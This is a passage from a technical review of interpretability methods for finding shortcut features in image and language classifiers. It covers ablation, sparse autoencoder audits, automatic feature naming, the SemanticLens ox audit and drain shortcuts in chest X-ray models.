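Gradients and ablation can both miss features on which the output depends entirely. Suppose the output is the smaller of 1 and the sum of two features:

y = min(1, a₁ + a₂)

Let a₁ respond to the drain's tube and a₂ to the place where the tube enters the chest, and let both equal 1. Their sum is 2, but the output is capped at 1. A slight change in either feature doesn't change the output, so both gradients are zero. Removing one feature leaves a sum of 1, so the output is still 1. Removing both reduces the output to 0.

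| Test | Tube | Entry point | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Integrated gradients does better because it averages the gradients along a path that starts from zero. As both features rise together, the output rises until each reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1. Each gradient is therefore 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which averages to 0.5. DeepLIFT cannot give both features zero either, because its scores must add up to the whole change in the output. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) notes that DeepLIFT with a reference of zero can coincide with the gradient times the input. They differ here because the ceiling is a constant that does not shrink along with the features.

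A tool that ranks features by removing them one at a time would put the tube and its entry point at the bottom of the list, next to the "R" marker. The reviewer might then approve a network whose answer depends only on the drain. Such duplicates are probably common, given the repeated badger neurons in the ImageNet review and the split entries in large dictionaries. Integrated gradients would at least keep both features on the list, but a developer who deleted only one of them would see no change in the output.

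Removing features one at a time can also exaggerate their total effect. If the output is a₁ × a₂ and both features equal 1, removing either one takes the output from 1 to 0. Each feature therefore has a measured effect of 1, and the two effects add up to twice the output.

So a tool should remove features in groups as well as one at a time. It can't try every group, since a layer of 2,048 neurons has about 2.1 million pairs alone. It's more practical to group features that have similar examples or are active on the same inputs, and remove each group together. But some groups will contain features with opposite effects, as the button filters had, and removing these together could hide both effects.

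### Dictionary entries that never activate

Ablation can also reveal that the reviewer has the wrong entry. Researchers often count a known feature as found when an SAE entry's decoder direction is nearly the same as the feature's. But the encoder determines when the entry activates, so an entry's direction can match the feature's even when its activations don't. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) audits how often this happens.

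Most of the audit concerns a tiny artificial network that squeezes 32 features into eight numbers and reconstructs them. The network represented 22 of the features well and dropped the rest. Bal trained SAEs with 128 entries on the eight numbers. One kept four entries per input and matched the features well. Another kept 13 and was a deliberately degraded example. For each of the 22 features, Bal took the entry with the closest direction, ran 500 inputs that contained only that feature, set the entry to zero and measured the change in the output. A similar test on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small used topics in place of known features.

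| Autoencoder | Matched features | Removing the entry had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial network, degraded | 22 | 17 |
| Artificial network, well trained | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-2 Small, published | 7 | 1 |

In all of these failures the entry had stayed at zero although the feature was present, so there was nothing to remove.

The figure of 17 is less alarming than it looks because, according to the detailed results, only one of those features passed the usual test for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Bal's abstract presents all 17 as having passed. The other 16 were poor matches, so it is hardly surprising that they stayed at zero. When Bal repeated the experiment with a fully reproducible procedure, 18 of the 22 features in the degraded SAE passed the test, and three of those 18 had no effect. Three out of 18 is the fairer figure, and the large change between runs shows how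 much the counts depend on a single round of training. The well-trained SAE again had two failures out of 22.

Those two failures are more instructive because the matches were almost perfect, with similarities above 0.999. The artificial network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, and the SAE learned one entry for each pair. The SAE cannot give an entry a negative value, so the entry activates for one feature and stays at zero for the other. The similarity measure ignores the sign and counts both as found. Better training does not help, since it only makes the match more exact. Yet when Bal forced such an entry to a negative value, the output for the missed feature changed strongly, so the entry can still be used to change a feature it cannot detect.

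The evidence from GPT-2 is limited. For each of 83 topics, such as astronomy and beekeeping, Bal wrote eight texts about the topic and eight that were not, and estimated the topic's direction from the difference between the two sets. Because these estimates are rough, the threshold for a match was only 0.5, but only seven topics met it. One of the seven failed the test, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to 58%. The test also covered only one layer of one small model.

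The entries that did activate may be a bigger worry. Across the seven topics, removing the matched entry typically changed the scores of words on its own topic only 1.6 times as much as the scores of words on other topics, compared with 134 times for the well-trained SAE on the artificial network. One entry was also the closest match for eight topics, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

The audit shows that the problem exists, but its samples are too small to show how common it is. A reviewer who thinks she has found the drain entry can check for the problem with little effort by running a few hundred films with drains through the encoder and seeing whether the entry activates on any of them.

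### Holding down the share of false discoveries

Testing thousands of entries creates another problem, because some will pass by luck. An SAE for a small language model may have 32,768 entries. If none of them had anything to do with sentiment, a test with a 5% error rate would still pass about 1,640. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies the knockoff method, an existing statistical technique, to keep down the share of such false discoveries. It works as follows:

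1. Record the entries' activations on a set of labelled texts.
2. For each entry, generate a knockoff, which is an artificial column of numbers with the same correlations to the other entries but no information of its own about the labels.
3. Train one classifier to predict the labels from the entries and their knockoffs together.
4. Compare each entry with its knockoff: W = |weight of the entry| − |weight of the knockoff|.
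5. Keep the entries whose W is at or above a threshold t.

An entry that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of entries that lose by t or more is therefore an estimate of how many useless entries win by t or more. To aim for at most 10% false discoveries, the method uses the smallest t for which:

(1 + number of entries with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number of entries with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.10

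Enkhbayar tried this on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method needs more texts than entries, so the test covered only the 512 most active ones. It kept 129 of them at a threshold of 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 entries can have scored below their knockoffs by that margin, since (1 + 11) ÷ 129 is just over 9%.

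Enkhbayar suggests that researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 are false positives, but the guarantee only limits the average share over many repetitions, so this list could contain more. The guarantee also depends on the knockoffs matching the entries' statistical behaviour. Enkhbayar draws the knockoffs from a normal distribution, so they would almost never be exactly zero, whereas SAE entries are exactly zero on many inputs. One of the highest-ranked entries was active on only 5% of the sentences. The 10% is therefore best treated as a rough target.

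The result also does not establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 383 entries are noise. Redundancy is a problem for this statistical test too. Two entries that duplicate each other can both fail it, because neither adds much to the prediction once the classifier has the other.

The method's main limitation for validation is that it tests whether an entry helps predict the correct label, not whether the network's output depends on it. In a chest X-ray classifier, a drain entry would pass easily even if the classifier ignored drains, because drains and the label are correlated in the data. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association does not imply causal importance and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions. A reviewer could use knockoffs to shorten the list and then ablate the remaining entries, though limiting the test to the most active entries may already have excluded rare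 shortcuts.

### Changing the feature in the image

Changing the input avoids the problem with duplicates. Erasing the drain from a film simultaneously removes the evidence for every internal feature that responds to drains, and in the ceiling example, the output falls from 1 to 0. Some edits are simple, such as pasting a copyright tag onto a picture of a Ferrari. But researchers can't paste in a change such as coarser skin, so they train a second network, called a generator, to produce altered versions of a photograph, known as counterfactual images.

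DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, tested five classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps, on telling melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. For each classifier and each of two image collections, they trained a generator to turn a photograph into two versions, one that the classifier rates as benign and one that it rates as malignant. The training favoured realistic versions that stayed close to the original. They also modified an existing method so that training did not reward changes that had no effect on the classifier. Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics card.

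Two dermatologists then compared the versions side by side without knowing which was which. For each pair, they judged which version looked more like melanoma, then named every difference they could see and its direction, such as more prominent skin lines in one version. They described the differences in their own words at first, and later could also choose from a list compiled from those answers. There were 192 pairs for each classifier, 960 in all. A set of 20 took about half an hour, so the comparison took each dermatologist about 24 hours, on top of the time they spent screening out flawed images.

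The dermatologists noted darker pigment in the lesion in most pairs. Darker pigment generally made the classifiers more likely to predict melanoma, and dermatologists look for this sign too. The exception was ModelDerm, which was more likely to classify a lesion with darker pigment as harmless in images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. Its training data contained no such images.

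Other differences, including brown spots, hair and texture in the surrounding skin, and how pink the picture was, are not signs that dermatologists commonly use. The same difference could push one classifier towards "malignant" and another towards "benign". In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was associated with "malignant", most often for a classifier whose training images showed only light skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not determine whether skin tone or lighting was responsible, because the generators may have changed the two together. They also caution that the number of pairs in which a difference appears does not measure how strongly it affects the output. A change too slight for the dermatologists to notice may still have a large effect.

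To check the finding about pinkness, the researchers shifted the colours of all 20,260 images in the dermatoscope collection and ran the classifiers again. As the pairs had suggested, pinker images received more benign scores from one classifier and more malignant scores from another. This is good evidence, because software can change colour without changing anything else. No existing technique could change most of the other features, such as a lesion's pigment pattern, in isolation. The evidence for those is indirect. The generator changed them, and its training did little to encourage irrelevant changes.

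When several features change at once, it is hard to tell how much each affected the output. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) used a generator whose internal settings each tend to control one visible property. They moved one setting at a time up or down by a fixed amount, regenerated the image and recorded the change in the classifier's output. They then ranked the settings by the share of images in which the output changed by more than 0.15. They discarded any setting that moved the output in opposite directions.

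They applied this to eight tasks, using outer-eye photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. For each of the top settings, a specialist (an ophthalmologist or a chest radiologist) had to work out what had visibly changed. A panel that also included engineers and social scientists then discussed why the property might help the classifier. The property could be a sign of the disease, a side effect of how staff took the pictures, or a reflection of social differences between patients.

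Many of the properties were well-known signs, such as types of cataract or an enlarged heart, but others were not. Eye make-up was associated with predictions of low haemoglobin, perhaps because women wear it more often and have lower haemoglobin on average. Underexposed X-rays were associated with predictions of an abnormality. Lang and colleagues present the panel's explanations as hypotheses for further research. Changing one setting at a time shows that the altered image gets a different score, but not why make-up and low haemoglobin are associated in the data.

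Both methods depend on the generator changing only what it appears to change. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly distinguish generated retinal images from real ones, but even a perfectly realistic image may contain a second, unintended change. A generator trained on chest X-rays in which drains and collapsed lungs usually appear together might erase part of the lung edge along with the drain. The fall in the score would then exaggerate the network's reliance on drains.

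Researchers can test for this when they know the true pattern of a disease. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes a study that added disease patterns to brain scans or removed those patterns, and found that the changes correlated highly with the true patterns. For the chest films, a radiologist would have to compare the two versions and confirm that the lung edge is still there.

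## Naming features automatically and picking out the suspicious ones

Attribution and ablation can show that a score depends on feature no. 212, but the reviewer still has to find out what no. 212 represents. In the ImageNet reviews, people looked at the examples for a few thousand features and judged each one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers have tried to automate the naming. Some have also automated judging which features are shortcuts.

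### Matching examples to text

For images, the usual method uses a second network that handles both pictures and text. The best known is CLIP, which learned from captioned images to give similar vectors (lists of numbers) to a picture and a text that describes it. CLIP-Dissect used this similarity to label neurons without the hand-drawn outlines that Network Dissection requires.

SemanticLens, the tool by Dreyer and colleagues, names a neuron in four steps:

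1. Collect the image patches that activate the neuron most. On ImageNet, 30 patches gave a stable result.
2. Turn each patch into a vector with CLIP or a similar network, and average the vectors.
3. Compare this average with the vector of every label on a list that the user has written.
4. Assign the label with the highest alignment, or no label if the alignment is below a threshold.

The alignment is a difference between two cosine similarities:

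alignment = similarity to the label − similarity to an empty text

The subtraction removes the baseline similarity that the patches have to any text. Suppose a neuron's average vector has a similarity of 0.30 to "chest drain", 0.26 to "lung edge" and 0.22 to an empty text. Subtracting 0.22 leaves alignments of 0.08 for "chest drain" and 0.04 for "lung edge", so the neuron gets the name "chest drain".

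If the user had not thought of drains, "lung edge" would have been the best label on the list. With a threshold of 0.03, the tool would then have given a shortcut the name of a core feature. A threshold of 0.05 would have left the neuron unnamed, which is better because a person would know to look at it. But a stricter threshold also leaves more neurons for people to examine.

The borrowed network must also be trained on images from the relevant field. Ordinary CLIP may well fail to distinguish a chest drain from a heart monitor cable. Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions to name the neurons of a melanoma classifier, and *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) does the same for breast X-rays with a network trained on mammograms.

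Some neurons have no good name because their examples have nothing in common. SemanticLens calculates a neuron's clarity as the average similarity between pairs of its examples. To detect polysemantic neurons, it splits the examples into two clusters and measures how far apart they are. Dreyer and colleagues compared these measures with the judgements of more than 200 Mechanical Turk workers and found correlations above 0.74. A tool could therefore warn the reviewer when a neuron's examples look unrelated, although the measures cover only the examples that activate the neuron most strongly.

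A clear name is also not necessarily unique. In one ResNet-50, more than a hundred neurons were related to dogs. A network may also use two neurons with similar names differently. Dreyer and colleagues note that zebra stripes and the stripes of a striped boarfish are similar in meaning, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may use them very differently.

### Describing examples with a language model

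A language model can name a feature in its own words, so nobody has to draw up a list of possible names first. This is the usual approach for features of language models, where the examples are texts. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a typical pipeline. For each entry in an SAE's dictionary, it sorts documents into groups by how strongly the entry responds to them, with a separate group for documents that don't activate it. It takes ten documents from across the groups, cuts each to a snippet around the token with the highest activation, and marks every token above 10% of the entry's maximum activation. Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then describes in at most 20 words what the entry responds to.

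The second half of the pipeline tests the description. The model receives the description and 50 documents, and predicts which group each document came from. A bad description should lead to bad predictions. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true groups, which is 1 if the model gets the order entirely right.

Here the same model writes and uses the description, so wording that only this model interprets correctly could still score well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has two models, from the Qwen and Mistral families, test each other's descriptions. The test texts come from articles not used to write the descriptions. Each test includes up to 50 texts that activate the feature, 50 random texts that don't, and up to 50 harder texts that don't activate it but do activate another feature with a similar direction. Without the harder texts,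 a vague description such as "legal text" could pass because it distinguishes a contract from a recipe, though not from a court ruling.

### How to score a name

Names can be too broad or too narrow, and many common scores detect only one of these faults. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron responds to the dogs and the cat, so its correct name is "pet". Here recall is the share of the pictures activating the neuron that fit the name, and precision is the share of the pictures fitting the name that activate the neuron. Overlap is the measure from Network Dissection, applied to whole pictures.

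| Name | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, "animal" scores as highly as "pet" on recall, and "dog" scores as highly as "pet" on precision. Only overlap ranks "pet" first. Researchers often show people the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the name fits them. This measures only recall, as *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) also objects. A reviewer who checks twelve patches of tubes against the name "medical device" would find that it fits all twelve, even if the neuron responds only to tubes.

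Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for how well a name fits a neuron, using neurons from image and language models. They made a correct name too narrow by randomly removing half of the inputs it applied to. In a second test, they made it too broad by adding as many wrong inputs as it had right ones. A usable score should fall in both tests, and to pass, it had to do so for more than 90% of the neurons. Five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, and two that combine precision and recall (the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve). Recall never fell when the name became too broad.

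The AUC fell for only 59% of neurons when the name became too broad. Suppose a feature is active on one of 1,000 inputs, and its name fits that input and one other. The feature is inactive on half the inputs its name fits, but the AUC is still 0.9995 because the name correctly excludes the other 998. The problem is worst for rare features, and SAEs produce many of those.

Poor sampling can make a good scoring method unreliable. To save effort, some pipelines test a name on a mixture of the strongest examples and random inputs. With this mixture, correlation detected overly broad names for only 60% of neurons, down from 99.9% when Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs evenly. Random inputs seldom include the near misses that would show that a name is too broad, so the harder texts in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* are a sensible addition.

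Another test is to write or generate new inputs that fit the name and see whether they activate the feature. This test has the opposite bias, because it misses names that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all cats but is named "black cat", every new picture of a black cat will activate it, and the name will seem correct. A reviewer needs both kinds of test to catch both faults.

### How often the names are wrong

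Researchers score names so differently that their results cannot be combined into one error rate. Most of the evidence comes from language models, where the most common fault is that names are too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives an early example, in which a feature responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still got a high score.

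*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two newer cases from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE entries with automatic names. One entry had a name about web development instructions, but texts written to fit that name did not activate it. It responded to the programming language Dart. The other was named for third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper uses both cases to promote a rival naming method, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

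*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) put feature descriptions through a very demanding test, replacing features inside a language model with predictions made from their descriptions alone. Without a statistical correction to the predicted values, replacing even 20% of the features hurt the model's performance. The correction helped a lot, but the result was still no better than setting the output of that whole part of the network to zero. The main reason was that the descriptions were not specific enough, so the predictions had features firing where they should have been inactive. A reviewer needs less from a feature's name, which has to tell her that the feature responds to drains but not how strongly it responds to each one.

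A name can also be accurate and still fail to identify its feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 features that experts had named by hand in two small language models. These features had only 235 different names, and 82.1% shared a name with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features in 18 places in the models. The experts often wrote more precise notes, for instance that one of these features was active in algebra, but a tool that keeps only the short name loses that information.

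McCann expects automatic names to be shared at least as often, but did not test any. The collection also contains many grammar features, such as those for singular and plural subjects, and a more varied one might have fewer shared names. Shared names are sometimes harmless for validation. If five features are all called "chest drain" and all respond to drains, the name helps the reviewer find them and ablate them together. A shared name causes problems when the reviewer should judge the features differently. For example, "thin line across the chest" could describe a feature that responds to a drain or one that responds to the edge of a collapsed lung.

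McCann proposes testing whether a name distinguishes its feature from a similar one. A judge sees two texts, one that activates only the named feature and one that activates only the similar feature, and uses the name to decide which is which. A name that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, the same as guessing. Testing a feature against eight similar ones, with four pairs of texts for each, would take roughly 32 times as many judgements per feature as a single ordinary test, so the method is more practical for a shortlist than for a whole dictionary.

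Several runs of one model can agree on a wrong classification because they are likely to share the model's misunderstandings. In *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), three separate runs of GPT-5.6 Sol classified 93.4% of 91 features the same way, based on the tokens most closely tied to each feature. This agreement shows that the model is consistent, but it is weaker evidence that the classifications are correct.

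Some teams filter out weak names before using them. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a language model judges whether a feature's examples share one meaning, with instructions to be wary of descriptions like "things" or "important words". Other teams have people check a sample. For *Less is Enough* (2026), GPT-4o-mini selected features relevant to a task, and two annotators each checked 100 of the selected features per task. Based on the results, the researchers judged the selection reliable. But checking only selected features can't reveal any that were wrongly rejected. In validation, missing a shortcut is more dangerous than wrongly including a feature, and finding shortcuts that GPT-4o-mini missed would require checking a sample of the rejected features too.

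### An audit of the "ox" class

Dreyer and colleagues use the same alignment score to sort features as well as name them. The reviewer writes one list of valid features for a class and another of spurious ones. SemanticLens compares each neuron with every entry on both lists and keeps the best match from each:

valid alignment = highest alignment with any valid feature

spurious alignment = highest alignment with any spurious feature

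It then adds the neuron's relevance from Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP). A relevant neuron with a positive spurious alignment is suspicious. A person examines any relevant neuron that matches neither list.

For "ox" in an ImageNet ResNet-50, the valid features included curved horns, a wide muzzle and a large muscular body, while the spurious ones included palm trees, watermarks and "Indian person". The audit found that the network used neurons for horns and short, rough fur, but also for palm trees, carts and Indian people. These last three appear in the training photographs because many of the photographs show farmers ploughing or driving ox-carts.

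An earlier pass had left several relevant neurons without a label, and the researchers found the palm trees, the Indian people and the watermarks by looking at those neurons' examples by hand. Dreyer and colleagues describe SemanticLens as "operating without human input", which is true of the matching but not of this audit. The software reduced the number of neurons that someone had to look at, and once a person had named the new shortcuts, it could search for them in other classes. The neuron for Indian people was also relevant for "butcher shop" and "rickshaw", and the watermark neuron for "safe" and "bulletproof vest".

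A single name can also be unreliable. The paper describes neuron 179 of one layer as responding to long fur, and later lists the same neuron as the one for Indian people. This may be a misprint. If it is not, the neuron is polysemantic, and a reviewer who saw only the label "long fur" would have approved it.

Next, the researchers tested whether the suspicious features alone could make the network answer "ox". They generated images of palm trees, carts or Indian people without an ox, and compared the network's "ox" scores on these with its scores on real photographs of oxen. As with Spurious ImageNet, a lower AUC means the network depends more on the shortcut.

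| Generated images show | AUC |
|---|---|
| One of the three features | above 0.98 |
| All three together | 0.91 |

With any one feature in the picture, a random palm tree outscored a random ox only rarely, less than 2% of the time. With all three, it did so 9% of the time, and "ox" was among the network's five most likely answers, out of 1,000, for more than half of the images. An audit that tested each feature alone would have missed most of the effect, just as removing features one at a time can miss features that have the same effect as each other.

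Even 0.91 is much better than the mean of 0.630 that Neuhaus and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50 on their own test set, but they had collected photographs that already fooled at least two networks. The ox test shows how far palm trees and carts can stand in for an ox, but not how well the network recognizes an ox in a European barn, which is the equivalent of a collapsed lung without a drain.

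Dreyer and colleagues repeated the audit for 26 more ImageNet classes and found spurious or background features in every one. The network relied partly on snow to identify shovels, on children to identify screwdrivers and on Black people to identify steel drums. The last of these could make the network less accurate for some groups of people, so it deserves attention even if the effect is small. The audit records a neuron's highest relevance on any test image, so a shortcut that mattered for a single photograph can appear on the list. The result therefore doesn't show how many of the network's answers would change without these features.

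The share of neurons that match neither list also depends on the network. VGG-16, an older and less accurate design, has several polysemantic neurons, which generally align less well with any one label. Reviewers of such a network would have to examine more neurons by hand.

### Pruning the suspicious neurons

The obvious way to repair a model with suspicious neurons is to delete them. Dreyer and colleagues tried this on a VGG-16 trained to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions. Dermatologists look for asymmetry, ragged borders, uneven colour, large diameter and change over time. The list of valid features therefore included ones such as a ragged border and a blue-white veil over the lesion, while the list of spurious features included rulers, plasters, hair and red skin.

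The audit found neurons for both kinds. Red skin and blue plasters contributed strongly to the answer "not melanoma", and rulers slightly more to "melanoma". None of these should influence a diagnosis. The researchers then made two repaired versions of the network. They made the first by pruning, removing 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer and leaving everything else unchanged. They made the second by retraining the network on altered data. They dropped training images that contained the artefacts and pasted artificial rulers, plasters and similar objects onto other images at random, so that these were no longer associated with either answer.

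Both repairs improved accuracy on clean images. For melanoma, Dreyer and colleagues report a rise from 71.4% to 72.8%, giving one pair of figures for the two repairs together. A reviewer who checked only accuracy on clean images might have concluded that pruning had worked.

The researchers also added the artefacts to clean test images by pasting in rulers and plasters cut from real photographs or by tinting the whole image red. Pruning made the network only slightly less sensitive to these changes. Under the red tint, the pruned network's accuracy on lesions other than melanoma still fell by over 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced the sensitivity.

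The audit had linked red skin to "not melanoma", so a red tint should have made the network more likely to classify these lesions correctly. Instead, the network called more of them melanoma. Some of the remaining neurons must therefore respond to the tint and push the network toward "melanoma". They may have escaped deletion because they are polysemantic or because they matched "red skin" too weakly to get the label, or they may be responding to changes the tint makes outside the skin. Deleting neurons by label removes only the part of the network's dependence on redness that the labels identify.

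The audit still helped with the repair that worked, because it showed the researchers which artefacts to look for in the training images and which to paste in. Pahde et al. (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, likewise report finding and reducing shortcuts in three types of network on four medical datasets. After any such repair, the reviewer needs to test the network on images with the artefact added, because neither the clean accuracy nor the list of deleted neurons shows whether the network still depends on it.

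### Letting a language model pick out the shortcuts

With SemanticLens, a person writes the list of shortcuts. Fel and colleagues tried to automate that step too, in a study of the chest-drain problem. They work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability, so they have a commercial interest in showing that it works.

They created an extreme version of the problem with a training set of 1,152 X-rays from CheXpert, half showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and half showing neither. A classifier could therefore get every training X-ray right by detecting only the drain. They left an existing X-ray network, RAD-DINO, unchanged and trained only a final layer on top to produce the diagnosis.

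An SAE trained on RAD-DINO's activations supplied 12,288 candidate features. Fel and colleagues kept the 120 that best separated films with a collapsed lung from films without one. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, then described what each feature highlighted and gave it a score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran this step with two prompts. In the broader one, they asked whether the feature was a spurious cue instead of evidence of a collapsed lung, and in the narrower one, whether it marked a tube, drain, catheter or line.

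| Stage | Features left | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| SAE dictionary | 12,288 | Researchers set the size |
| Best at separating the two diagnoses | 120 | Researchers set the number |
| Score of 8 or more, broader prompt | 38 | Claude scored, researchers set the threshold |
| Score of 8 or more, narrower prompt | 24 | Claude scored, researchers set the threshold |

Both prompts picked out feature 216, an oblique tube crossing the lung. The broader one also picked out leads from heart monitors, text printed on the film and the black border at its edge. These are plausible shortcuts, and the model had no drain labels. But Fel and colleagues wrote the prompts. The narrower one names the shortcut, and even the broader one includes medical equipment among the things to look for. A reviewer who did not already suspect equipment might have written a less helpful prompt.

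Cutting the list to 120 before naming anything saves a lot of work, but it can drop features that matter and keep others for the wrong reason. Like a ranking by mean contribution, it tends to drop rare shortcuts, because they hardly separate the two diagnoses. It worked for drains because they separated the diagnoses perfectly in this training set. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) selected features of models that handle images and text by comparing how often each fired on two sets of questions, such as questions about spatial position and general questions. They kept a feature if the share of tokens it fired on was at least 5 percentage points higher in the first set and its odds of firing were at least three times as high. They then replaced the questions with neutral ones about the same images. In the spatial test,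 only about 60% of the candidates kept firing, so the rest had apparently responded to the wording of the questions and not to the images.

Fel and colleagues next used the selected features to correct the network. Within each diagnosis, they ranked films by how strongly the selected features responded, and paired films from the top 40% with films from the bottom 40%. The average difference between the activations of the paired films gave a direction that roughly meant "more drain". They added other directions in which the pairs differed, usually bringing the total to eight, to allow for drains on different sides and at different angles. Then they retrained the final layer with a penalty whenever its score depended on these directions.

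This approach covers more than pruning because a direction can involve every neuron in the layer, including those that respond only weakly to drains. The directions from both prompts also covered nearly all of the direction that Fel and colleagues computed from drain labels, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 is complete coverage. Eight random directions among the layer's 768 dimensions would typically score about 0.1. This is better evidence than the features' names that the selected features were related to drains.

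The films fall into four groups, with or without a collapsed lung and with or without a drain. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. It was 33.3% without a correction and 56.0% when the same final layer was trained on films in which drains and collapsed lungs were balanced. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0% using the directions from the language model's selection.

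The correction clearly helped, but the classifier was still poor. Its accuracy in the worst group was 56%, barely better than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. The comparison with balanced training is also imprecise. The test set held 100 patients, 25 in each group, so each patient accounts for 4 percentage points of a group's accuracy, and a measured 56% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 37% to 73%. Fel and colleagues averaged over three training runs, which reduces the effect of chance in training but not the uncertainty from testing on so few patients. A version that scores slightly higher than balanced training may therefore not be better.

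The correction also relied on drain labels, although the language model was not given them. Fel and colleagues computed the directions from 600 films, balanced so that each diagnosis had equal numbers with and without drains. They chose the settings, including the number of directions, by worst-group accuracy on another 100 patients whose drain status they knew. The drain labels came from an automatic detector, which is cheaper than a radiologist, but someone has to suspect drains before running it. A hospital that had not suspected drains could have used the language model to score the features, but it could not have balanced the films or chosen the settings in the same way.

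## Deciding what a person must still examine

Suppose the hospital now has a list of named features for its pneumothorax classifier, with a measured effect for each. Someone still has to decide which entries a person looks at. SemanticLens leaves neurons that match neither of its lists to the reviewer, and the same rule works for the rest of a tool's output. Software can clear an item only if the reviewer described beforehand what an acceptable item looks like and the item fits that description. For the chest films, this gives roughly the following plan:

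| What the tool returns | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| A feature that affects the output, matches an expected core feature and has a high-scoring name | Checks a random sample of these |
| A feature that affects the output and matches a known shortcut | Measures its effect on many films and decides whether the network is acceptable |
| A feature that affects the output and matches nothing expected | Looks at every one |
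| A feature that affects the output and has a vague or low-scoring name | Judges the examples and ignores the name |
| A prediction that uses features in an unusual mixture | Looks at the film and the features |
| A film on which the listed features do not reproduce the network's answer | Examines the film by other means |

Features whose removal changes nothing, alone or together with similar features, can wait.

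### Features without a reliable name

The reviewer has to examine the features that don't match any on the expected list, because that list contains only what somebody thought of. The palm trees in the "ox" audit were found this way. When a feature's name is missing or vague, such as "thin line across the chest", she has to judge the feature by the patches that activate it, including some that do so only weakly. No single score separates good names from bad ones in every network, but she can set a threshold for the one she is reviewing by checking a few names from each range of scores and seeing where they start to be wrong.

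In language models, starting with the features that have the largest effects can waste a reviewer's time. Many of these models produce enormous activations on a few tokens, and 70% to 99.9% of the variation in a middle layer can then lie along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines how this affects rankings by ablation, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on ten language models, several times each with different random starting values. In five of the models, 43 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

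The SAE apparently builds the dominant direction out of several features whose components in other directions cancel out. Removing one feature disrupts this cancellation and damages the output, so the feature looks important. Descriptions of such features can be almost useless. For the 100 most important features of Pythia-1.4B, one language model's descriptions let another predict where each feature was active with an AUC of only 0.551. The AUC rose to 0.732 when the researchers removed the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE.

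Someone who has already trained an SAE can get much of the benefit by dropping features that point even slightly along that direction. This excluded between 0.7% and 3.9% of the active features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 features recurred in other runs. Two Gemma models hardly had the problem, so it makes sense to check for it before correcting it.

### What the list leaves out

Because an SAE reproduces activations imperfectly, the list can understate the network's reliance on drains or omit them altogether.

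Developers usually report the share of variation that the SAE explains, but a dominant direction inflates this figure. If the direction accounts for a share w of the variation, then:

unexplained overall = w × unexplained along the direction + (1 − w) × unexplained elsewhere

In GPT-2, one direction accounts for 97% of the variation in the layer studied. The SAE reproduces this direction almost perfectly but misses about 14% of the remaining variation. That is only 0.03 × 0.14, or about 0.4%, of the total, so the developer can report that the SAE explains 99.6%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the reported figure was 99.96%, although the SAE missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. Similarly, for the image network DINOv2, the SAE missed 1.3% of the variation overall but 34.3% outside the dominant direction.

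Some published dictionaries don't have this flaw. The two figures are nearly equal for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, partly because some developers rescale the activations first. A reviewer should ask for the figure that excludes the dominant direction.

The leftover also affects the output. To measure how much, researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the network continue from there. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes this test on GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. Yet the same SAE scored 98.2% on the usual measure:

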